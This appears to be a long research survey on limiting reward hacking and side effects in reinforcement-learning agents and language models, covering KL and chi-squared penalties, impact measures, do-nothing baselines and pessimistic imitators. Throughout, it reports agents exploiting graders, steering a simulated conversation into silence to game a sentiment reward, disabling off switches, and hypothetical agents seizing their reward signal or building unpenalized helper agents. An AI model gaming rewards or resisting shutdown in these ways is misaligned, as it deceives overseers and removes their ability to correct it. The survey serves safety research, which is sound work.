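In the glucose task, comparing states as well as actions accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence made little difference. In the tomato task, comparing states and changing the divergence both helped. The text task has no separate results for states because the model writes only one response, so comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

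The evidence for chi-squared divergence is less consistent than the evidence for comparing states. On the text task, its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone reached −10.24, better than any chi-squared version. Every method there remained far below an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best penalty weights, so a designer without it would struggle to match these results.

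### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* replaces the fixed proxy with a max-min problem. The designer assumes only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. The agent then maximizes its reward under the least favorable function that fits this description. With the rewards scaled as before, its guarantee is:

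true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the earlier example with a divergence of 1, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The new bound therefore gives a better estimate of the improvement, but it doesn't certify any policy that the old one couldn't.

The training objectives differ more. At a correlation of 0.3, the max-min method's penalty weight is 3.2, compared with 0.95 in the original method. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights are close, at 0.48 and 0.44. The max-min method therefore applies a much larger penalty when the proxy is weak.

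In the experiments, max-min agents had higher worst-case rewards than agents trained with the original method, and their true rewards remained competitive. The worst-case comparison favors the max-min agents because they were trained to optimize worst-case reward. A second test sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min agents' rewards were higher on average and varied less than the original agents' across a wide range of correlations.

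Some of the original method's weakness came from its implementation. Its discriminator had too little training to recognize situations that the reference never reached, so the agents still visited some of them. More training greatly reduced those visits. The visits matter because the correlation doesn't restrict the reward in those situations, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The researchers excluded runs that entered such situations from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often those runs occurred. The discriminator detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

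The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. In the paper, the researchers used a search to select values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they say that no principled method exists for finding the best one.

### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) asked whether an occupancy penalty could favor the right policy even in principle. In four small gridworlds, they compared a safe reference policy, the intended policy and a hacking policy, scoring each by its observed reward minus λ times its distance from the reference policy.

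A weight low enough for the intended policy to score higher than the safe one can also let the hacking policy score higher than the intended one, as with the purchasing agent's three offers.

Opryshko and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten training runs in each gridworld. They used two ways of turning an agent's estimated values into a policy. One gave better-looking actions higher probabilities, and the other took the best-looking action except for 5 percent random moves. The table gives the share of runs in which some λ ranked the intended policy first:

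| Policy and measure | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded probabilities, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded probabilities, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no run had a suitable λ. Even where every run had one, the same value might not have worked for all of them.

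The test is limited because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty. Such training could produce a fourth policy that is better than the safe one without matching the intended one, and Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee only an improvement over the safe policy. The tomato results don't directly contradict the earlier success, because the two papers used different reference policies and different versions of the task. But the gridworld results show that a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can also prevent the behavior the designer wanted.

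### Good and bad novelty

A cap on any of the four measures restricts good actions as much as equally rare harmful ones. Suppose the reference takes each of two actions once in a million decisions, and one is a disaster while the other is a brilliant solution. Swapping the agent's probabilities for the two actions doesn't change the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence, the total variation or the largest ratio. A cap that limits the disaster's probability to 0.001 percent therefore also limits the solution's probability to that level. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the same point about asking an AI to cure cancer. The task calls for something unlikely, so the designer can't also restrict the AI to likely actions.

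Comparing states helps when harmful conduct leads to unusual situations and useful conduct doesn't. But the same novel step can be good or bad, as in the gridworld where an agent is supposed to push a box upward and a cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5. In one version, collecting the bonus repeatedly pushes the box down, so it is a hack. In another, the agent can collect the bonus without interfering with the box, so it is harmless.

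Opryshko and colleagues' own method distinguishes the two versions by predicting what the agent would learn with and without each surprising experience. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. It accepted every experience in the harmless version and rejected the hack in the other. Across seven tasks, agents trained with it performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

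The method doesn't need a safe policy as a reference, but it needs initial data free of hacks and relies on what the agent already values. If an agent had learned to value boosts in the boat race, the method would not stop it from circling to collect more of them.

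## Can doing nothing serve as the baseline?

Holding an agent to a reference policy requires some record of acceptable conduct, which may not exist for a new job. Impact penalties don't require such a record, because they compare the state of the world with a baseline state, usually the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. They are meant to prevent side effects, which are changes that the task doesn't require.

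*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why it uses a penalty instead of a hard limit. An agent that crosses a room by the shortest path may break a vase, and an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible change would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty can save the vase and still allow the omelette, because the agent loses less by taking slightly longer to walk around the vase than by breaking it and taking the penalty, while the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs.

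### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

Let s₀ be the state in which the agent starts, sₜ the state after t steps, and I(s) the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. Researchers have mainly considered three choices for the baseline state bₜ:

starting state: bₜ = s₀

inaction since the start: bₜ = I(I(… I(s₀))), with t steps of doing nothing

stepwise inaction: bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁)

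If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change in the world, including changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, a fault called interference.

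If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent has no reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But this baseline creates a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline the vase stays on the belt and breaks, so keeping it safe counts as a deviation at every step. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent loses 18 if it leaves the vase on the floor for 18 steps, but only 2 if it puts the vase back on the belt after 2 steps, and it keeps the 50 either way. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

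*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. The agent is penalised once, when it takes the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase on the floor, so leaving it there adds no penalty and putting it back would be a new deviation.

Comparing single steps misses delayed effects, though. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it eventually breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalised for the breakage. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and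 colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

### Measuring how much has changed

A designer can't measure an AI's impact just by counting physical changes. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a thought experiment in which an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

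One alternative is to measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ raised to the number of steps in the fastest route, where γ is at most 1. If no route exists, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is 1 whenever a route exists, however long it is. The unreachability measure is then 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

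Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

With two vases there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If both are intact in the baseline, the agent can reach all four states from it. After the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so with γ = 1 the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one state, so the deviation is 3/4, or 0.75.

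Each vase the agent breaks adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With ten vases, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect in future if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalized reward is:

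AUP reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves 10 attainable on the first and 30 on the second. An action that changes these to 8 and 33 has a total absolute change of 5. Dividing by the do-nothing total of 40 gives 0.125, and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.08.

The division also makes λ easier to interpret. In the test worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and the fraction equals 1. The agent then receives 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

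Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases in what an agent can achieve, so that the penalty covers resisting shutdown. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that hides or disables the switch increases what it can achieve. A measure that counts only decreases would not penalize this.

### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tested each pairing of baseline and measure in small grid-based worlds. Besides the sushi and the vase, there was a box that blocked the agent's way. The shortest route pushed it into a corner, where it stayed for good, and a slightly longer route left it recoverable. The table shows which tests each pairing failed:

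| Measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box, and vase if γ is below 1 | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, except in one version | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, with mixed results if only decreases count | None |

The exception was relative reachability with γ = 1 and a penalty only for decreases. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version gives the agent no penalty to offset. Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not influence its behaviour.

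On a scale from 0 for the harmful behavior to 1 for the best, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test, 0.98 in the vase test and 0 in the box test. The sushi and vase tests therefore show whether a penalty introduces a fault, and only the box test shows whether it prevents one. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, the researchers used the designer's true preferences to choose each penalty weight.

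In a fourth test, the agent could disable its off switch. With inaction since the start as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only decreases, but not when they counted all changes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting all changes also discourages improvements.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests with random auxiliary rewards. They used 30 rewards by default, but five were enough, which suggests that actions affecting one goal tend to affect many others. The version without rollouts failed the off-switch test because an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second. The values with and without disabling it at the first step were therefore 250 and 249, so the agent was penalized for a difference of 1 instead of the 250 it would lose in a real shutdown.

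*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single auxiliary reward to extend the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the method worked there with little overhead and without reducing performance on the task. He adds that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

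### When the agent should undo its work

After these tests, stepwise inaction looked like the best baseline. Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended going back to inaction since the start, because people sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions.

In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 10, and ignore the position of the door itself:

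| Baseline | Penalty if the agent leaves the door open | Penalty if it closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, only decreases count | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes count | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start, per step after the vase would break | 10 | 0 |

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised for breaking the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. Closing the door doesn't remove this penalty. If all changes count, closing the door even adds a second penalty for saving the vase, since doing nothing would now break it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post under Krakovna's forum name, describes the same fault in a car. Once the car is moving, doing nothing takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian, and the baseline gives the agent no reason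 to brake.

The proposed solution is to use inaction since the start as the baseline and let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the vase test, the designer would reward the agent for every step in which the vase is safe, instead of once for taking it off the belt, so the agent would forfeit reward by putting it back. Where this isn't feasible, Vika suggests restarting the baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline.

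Lindner and colleagues object to relying on the task reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to do so may also make the agent ignore side effects that follow the task. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown. They would prefer a baseline that distinguishes the consequences of completing the task, such as an intact vase, from the effects of steps along the way, such as an open door. If the designer has a causal graph of the task, the states to protect are those that the goal causes. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

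Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to close a door it opened a minute ago, but not to reverse something it did last year. Reversing old changes can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

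If the agent is driving a car on a highway, letting go of the wheel probably leads to a crash. Lindner and colleagues therefore argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that inaction is unsuitable for any task that needs continuous control. Using inaction since the start as the baseline doesn't help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead use the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. How well this works for the car depends on the deviation measure. If only decreases count, steering incurs no penalty, since a driver who stays on the road has more options than one who has crashed. If all changes count, steering is a very large deviation and the task reward has to outweigh the penalty. The decrease-only measure therefore suits the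 driver better, but it is also the one that let agents disable their off switch.

When doing nothing would cause a crash, using it as the baseline also hides smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but can't define such a default independently of the task. In a reply to Krakovna's post, Turner proposed training a simple policy that represents what normally happens and using it as the baseline. Either way, the designer again has to find an acceptable policy, and a do-nothing baseline was supposed to make that unnecessary.

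Rollouts have a similar weakness. They assume that the agent takes one action and then stops, so a robot that jumps can't plan its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

A recent adaptation for language-model agents also depends on a safe default. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) measure deviation from an action such as deferring to a person, and raise λ after each harmful outcome. They can guarantee a low rate of harm only if enough caution leads to safe behavior.

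### When every action looks large

In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement can eventually change the weather. The world then becomes very different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, whether or not the agent does any harm. Suppose the task is worth 50, and both a harmless way of doing it and one that sets off a hurricane produce a measured deviation of 100. If the penalty weight λ is above 0.5, the agent does nothing. If λ is below 0.5, the agent acts, but the penalty gives it no reason to choose the harmless way. Lindner and colleagues call the first result an inaction incentive. This incentive grows as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of these differences.

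A small reduction in λ can switch the agent from doing nothing to doing harm, just as it can switch the purchasing agent between the extremes of its three offers. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because an agent's movements can still change the weather.

Lindner and colleagues favor comparing probabilities, an idea from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designer would compare the probability of each state if the agent acts with its probability if it doesn't, averaged over the outside disturbances that also affect the weather, rather than compare one predicted future with another. If a storm has a 10 percent chance either way, the agent is not penalized for changing which days are stormy. In 2021 they knew of no implementation. The calculation would still need a model of the world without the agent's actions, as does any reference that nobody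 can observe.

### Whose options count

Even if an agent could perfectly predict what would happen if it did nothing, it still wouldn't know which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. If one process releases 10 kilograms of mostly toxic waste and another releases 50 kilograms of oxygen, the penalty favors the first. Whatever the penalty's weight, λ, the plant either shuts down or risks releasing toxic waste.

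Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do, rather than measuring by mass. Naiff and Goel describe a resulting loophole, in which an agent penalized for gaining power can build a second agent outside its control, whose abilities don't count as its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a related concern that these methods protect the agent's options rather than those of the people around it.

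*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using an experiment based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal square quickly, but it could also smash vats, some of which had a person trapped inside. Like AUP, the side-effect penalty used random auxiliary rewards and a stepwise inaction baseline, but it counted only decreases.

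| Measured outcome | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With penalty and empathy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Occupied vat in the way: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Occupied vat off the path: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

The penalty worked as its designers intended when the vats were empty. But when a person was inside a vat that blocked the agent's way, the penalty nearly eliminated rescues. The unpenalized agent had saved people by accident, because smashing the vat was the shortest route. Once penalized, it left the vat intact and the person trapped, just as if it had done nothing.

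Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a reward for improving the other person's situation. The agent estimates that situation by applying the values it has learned for itself, as if it were in the person's position. It still compares acting with doing nothing, but it now earns a reward when acting leaves the person better off. The estimate works in their small grid partly because the agent can fall into a vat during training and learn how bad it is to be trapped.

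## What if the reference cannot be observed?

A limit on deviation works only if the operators can observe the reference or work it out. There are three common reasons why they can't, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Why nobody can observe the reference | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing or out of date | Citigroup's price feed is down, or the market has moved since the last trade | Refuse to act until data arrive |
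| The reference never happened | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing | Model it |
| The reference is a person's conduct, known only from samples | What an experienced buyer would do with a kind of offer nobody has made before | Ask the person |

When the reference data are missing, it makes sense to block the agent's action, because the data usually arrive later. An outdated price is harder to notice because the check still runs and returns a normal-looking number, so the software also needs a maximum age for each price. When the reference is a counterfactual, waiting doesn't help, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The designer has to model it and accept the model's errors.

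A company has records of what its buyer did and can ask the buyer about cases the records don't cover. Developers of language models mostly rely on records alone. They train a model to imitate people's writing, then use the imitation as the reference policy for reinforcement learning. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues examine how this affects a KL limit.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

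In their simplest example, a trusted person always shows the tails side of a coin, and an imitator gives heads a probability of 1 percent. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it. But the agent shows heads 1 percent of the time and the person never does, so the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite. If the agent were allowed a KL divergence of 1 nat from the imitator, it could show heads 36 percent of the time.

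This happens because training and the limit use KL divergence in opposite directions. Training an imitator to predict a person minimizes KL(person ‖ imitator), an average weighted by the person's probabilities. This heavily penalizes an imitator for giving a low probability to something the person does, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something the person never does. The limit on the agent uses KL(agent ‖ imitator), which can stay small even when the agent does things the person never would, because the imitator gives those things some probability.

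### What a new situation leaves open

A Bayesian imitator starts with many models of the person it imitates, each with a prior weight. After every action it observes, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

Suppose one model of the buyer is "order from supplier A" and another is "order from supplier A until it changes its name, then order from whichever supplier offers the biggest discount". Both make the same predictions until the name changes, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value until then, however many records there are.

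The starting weights favour simpler models. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list itself. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction, covers every computable model and gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight.

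Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to an imitator of this kind at the moment when an event E happens for the first time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a policy π\* that earns nearly the highest reward available.
2. For every model of the person, write a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and follows π\* afterwards.
3. The copy needs at most Δ more bits than the original, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
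4. The copy and the original made identical predictions before E, so the data have not changed this ratio.
5. Together, the copies hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it.
6. The log-ratio between π\* and the imitator is then never more than Δ bits, so KL(π\* ‖ imitator) is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats.

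The extra length is:

Δ = K(E) + K(reward function) + K(target) + d

The program needs these bits to recognize the event, compute the reward, set a reward target, and search for a policy that reaches it. The total doesn't depend on how the person would have behaved after E, or on how long the agent keeps running. An agent can act like the imitator for years without using any of its KL budget, then use it to switch to π\* when something new happens.

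The theorem is about reward, so it points to a safety problem only if getting near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent, which might get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal.

More training data helps because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one is more complex and K(E) is larger. But the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event that the clock reaches step T, and some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. Such a step may lie far beyond the agent's working life, so the proof doesn't show that simple new events are common. The paper's evidence that they are common is an analogy with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road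 conditions despite enormous datasets.

The bound may also be loose. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but a program that searches for good policies could easily take 5,000 bits in an ordinary programming language, which would allow a KL divergence of about 3,500 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe.

Total variation would be worse, as it restricts rare disasters least. Even if the reference were a perfect copy of the person, it would make only reward-maximizing actions more likely.

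### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether a small budget can fail in practice, the researchers trained an agent on top of the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that only predicts text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The base model also served as the reference policy.

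An ordinary KL penalty for each token proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was too weak to restrain it, and a penalty heavy enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a network that kept to a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. After a few empty turns, the base model also predicted more of them, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force constant silence, but it used nearly the whole budget moving towards it.

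The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

If a pattern appears in one of every 22,000 conversations under the reference, an agent that produces it every time deviates from the reference by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly stayed silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the imitation of them, as in the coin example. This is an estimate, since nobody can measure the distance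 to those people directly.

They also doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. More of each conversation came after the switch to silence, when staying silent used little of the budget.

The experiment shows that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that high-reward policies are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent earned much less reward than in the others.

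Mixtral is also an old model by now, and developers now train many reasoning models without a KL penalty. The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' 2025 version still describes all leading language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive model, which is no longer true of those reasoning models.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a later test of a related question, though not a replication. Without regularization, a model learned to exploit its grader, and its reward hacking rate reached 49.8 percent under a "Programmer" prompt prefix, while the untrained model never did this. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the model lost most of the benefit of training. A tight enough limit can therefore stop an exploit that the reference rarely produces. The test does not show whether an agent with a small fixed budget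 would find some other simple trick.

### Do real networks resemble the ideal imitator?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction because they think a problem with it should worry developers whose systems move closer to that ideal. They cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent work on a bias towards simplicity in large networks.

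The same preference could count against the theorem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a prior favouring short descriptions makes hidden goals improbable, because 10 extra bits of goal-directed instructions reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. That protects someone who only samples from the imitator, but an agent that optimizes under a KL limit can cancel this factor by using 6.9 nats, which is within both limits in the Mixtral experiment.

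According to the paper, a theory with hidden goals would receive a second penalty for predicting the data less accurately. The copies in Cohen and colleagues' proof avoid this penalty because they match the original models until the new event.

A trained network might also depart from the ideal in exactly the situations that the theorem covers. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose KL gap from the ideal mixture is at most η bits. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared prediction error is at most about:

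log₂(1/w) + η/w

If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over environments by prior weight. Li and Teng prove that the large errors can occur. Their predictor replaces its forecasts with coin tosses after a rare opening sequence, which barely changes its average score.

A developer therefore can't infer much about a network's predictions in a rare situation from a low average training loss. The network might give a reward-seeking policy more probability there than the ideal imitator would, or almost none. We can't determine which from the theorem, but an imitator's good average performance is no reason to dismiss the theorem.

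### Asking when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference to the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its models of the person by their current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

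Suppose three models of the buyer remain:

| Predictor | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | – | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The pessimistic imitator asks the buyer 30 percent of the time. An agent regularized to the ordinary imitator can raise the probability of ordering from supplier C well above 2 percent, as with the coin. An agent regularized to the pessimistic imitator cannot use supplier C on its own initiative under any finite KL budget.

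The guarantee depends on keeping the true model of the person in the set. If that model has a prior weight of w, it stays there forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. For example, with w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, the probability is 99.9 percent. While the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. It follows that:

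KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

If the agent stays within a budget relative to the imitator, it therefore also stays within that budget relative to the person, which was not true of the coin. Cohen and colleagues state the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the imitator has to ask questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agency, where an imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It starts with about half a million models of the employee it imitates. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match that client's tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, and no client left in any of 20 runs. After 1,000 steps in one run, the plausible models assigned one recommendation probabilities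 from 11 to 44 percent, so the imitator used the lowest, 11 percent.

They also prove that questions become rarer, by showing that the cubes of the question probabilities have a finite sum. Their bound on this sum is extremely loose. With the travel agency's numbers, it is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768.

If one plausible model assigns probability 1 to the buyer choosing A and another assigns probability 1 to B, every action gets a probability of zero. The agent then has no permitted action of its own, so it must be allowed to decline to act, and a person must be available to answer it. It will need that person most often in new situations, where the models are most likely to disagree.

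The design also requires the models to include a correct model of the person, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many real contexts. Choosing α requires estimating the prior weight of that correct model, and they have no general method for doing so. The full calculation is intractable, so nobody has tested it as a reference for a language model. A developer could train several imitators and treat them as the plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Imitators trained on the same records may agree about a new situation only because they share a mistake.

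### Other uses of disagreement

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that developers can already run. It combines k models, at least s of which should be safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For any set of harmful outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

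Suppose there are three models and s is 2. One model gives a harmful output a probability of 30 percent, and the other two each give it 0.01 percent. If the algorithm draws this output, the chance that it accepts the output is only about 0.1 percent. Over ten rounds, the total risk of returning the output is at most 0.1 percent.

The algorithm abstains more often when the models overlap less. If each round has a 50 percent chance of producing an acceptable output, all ten rounds fail 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, they all fail 90 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, since even harmless language models may overlap very little. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation.

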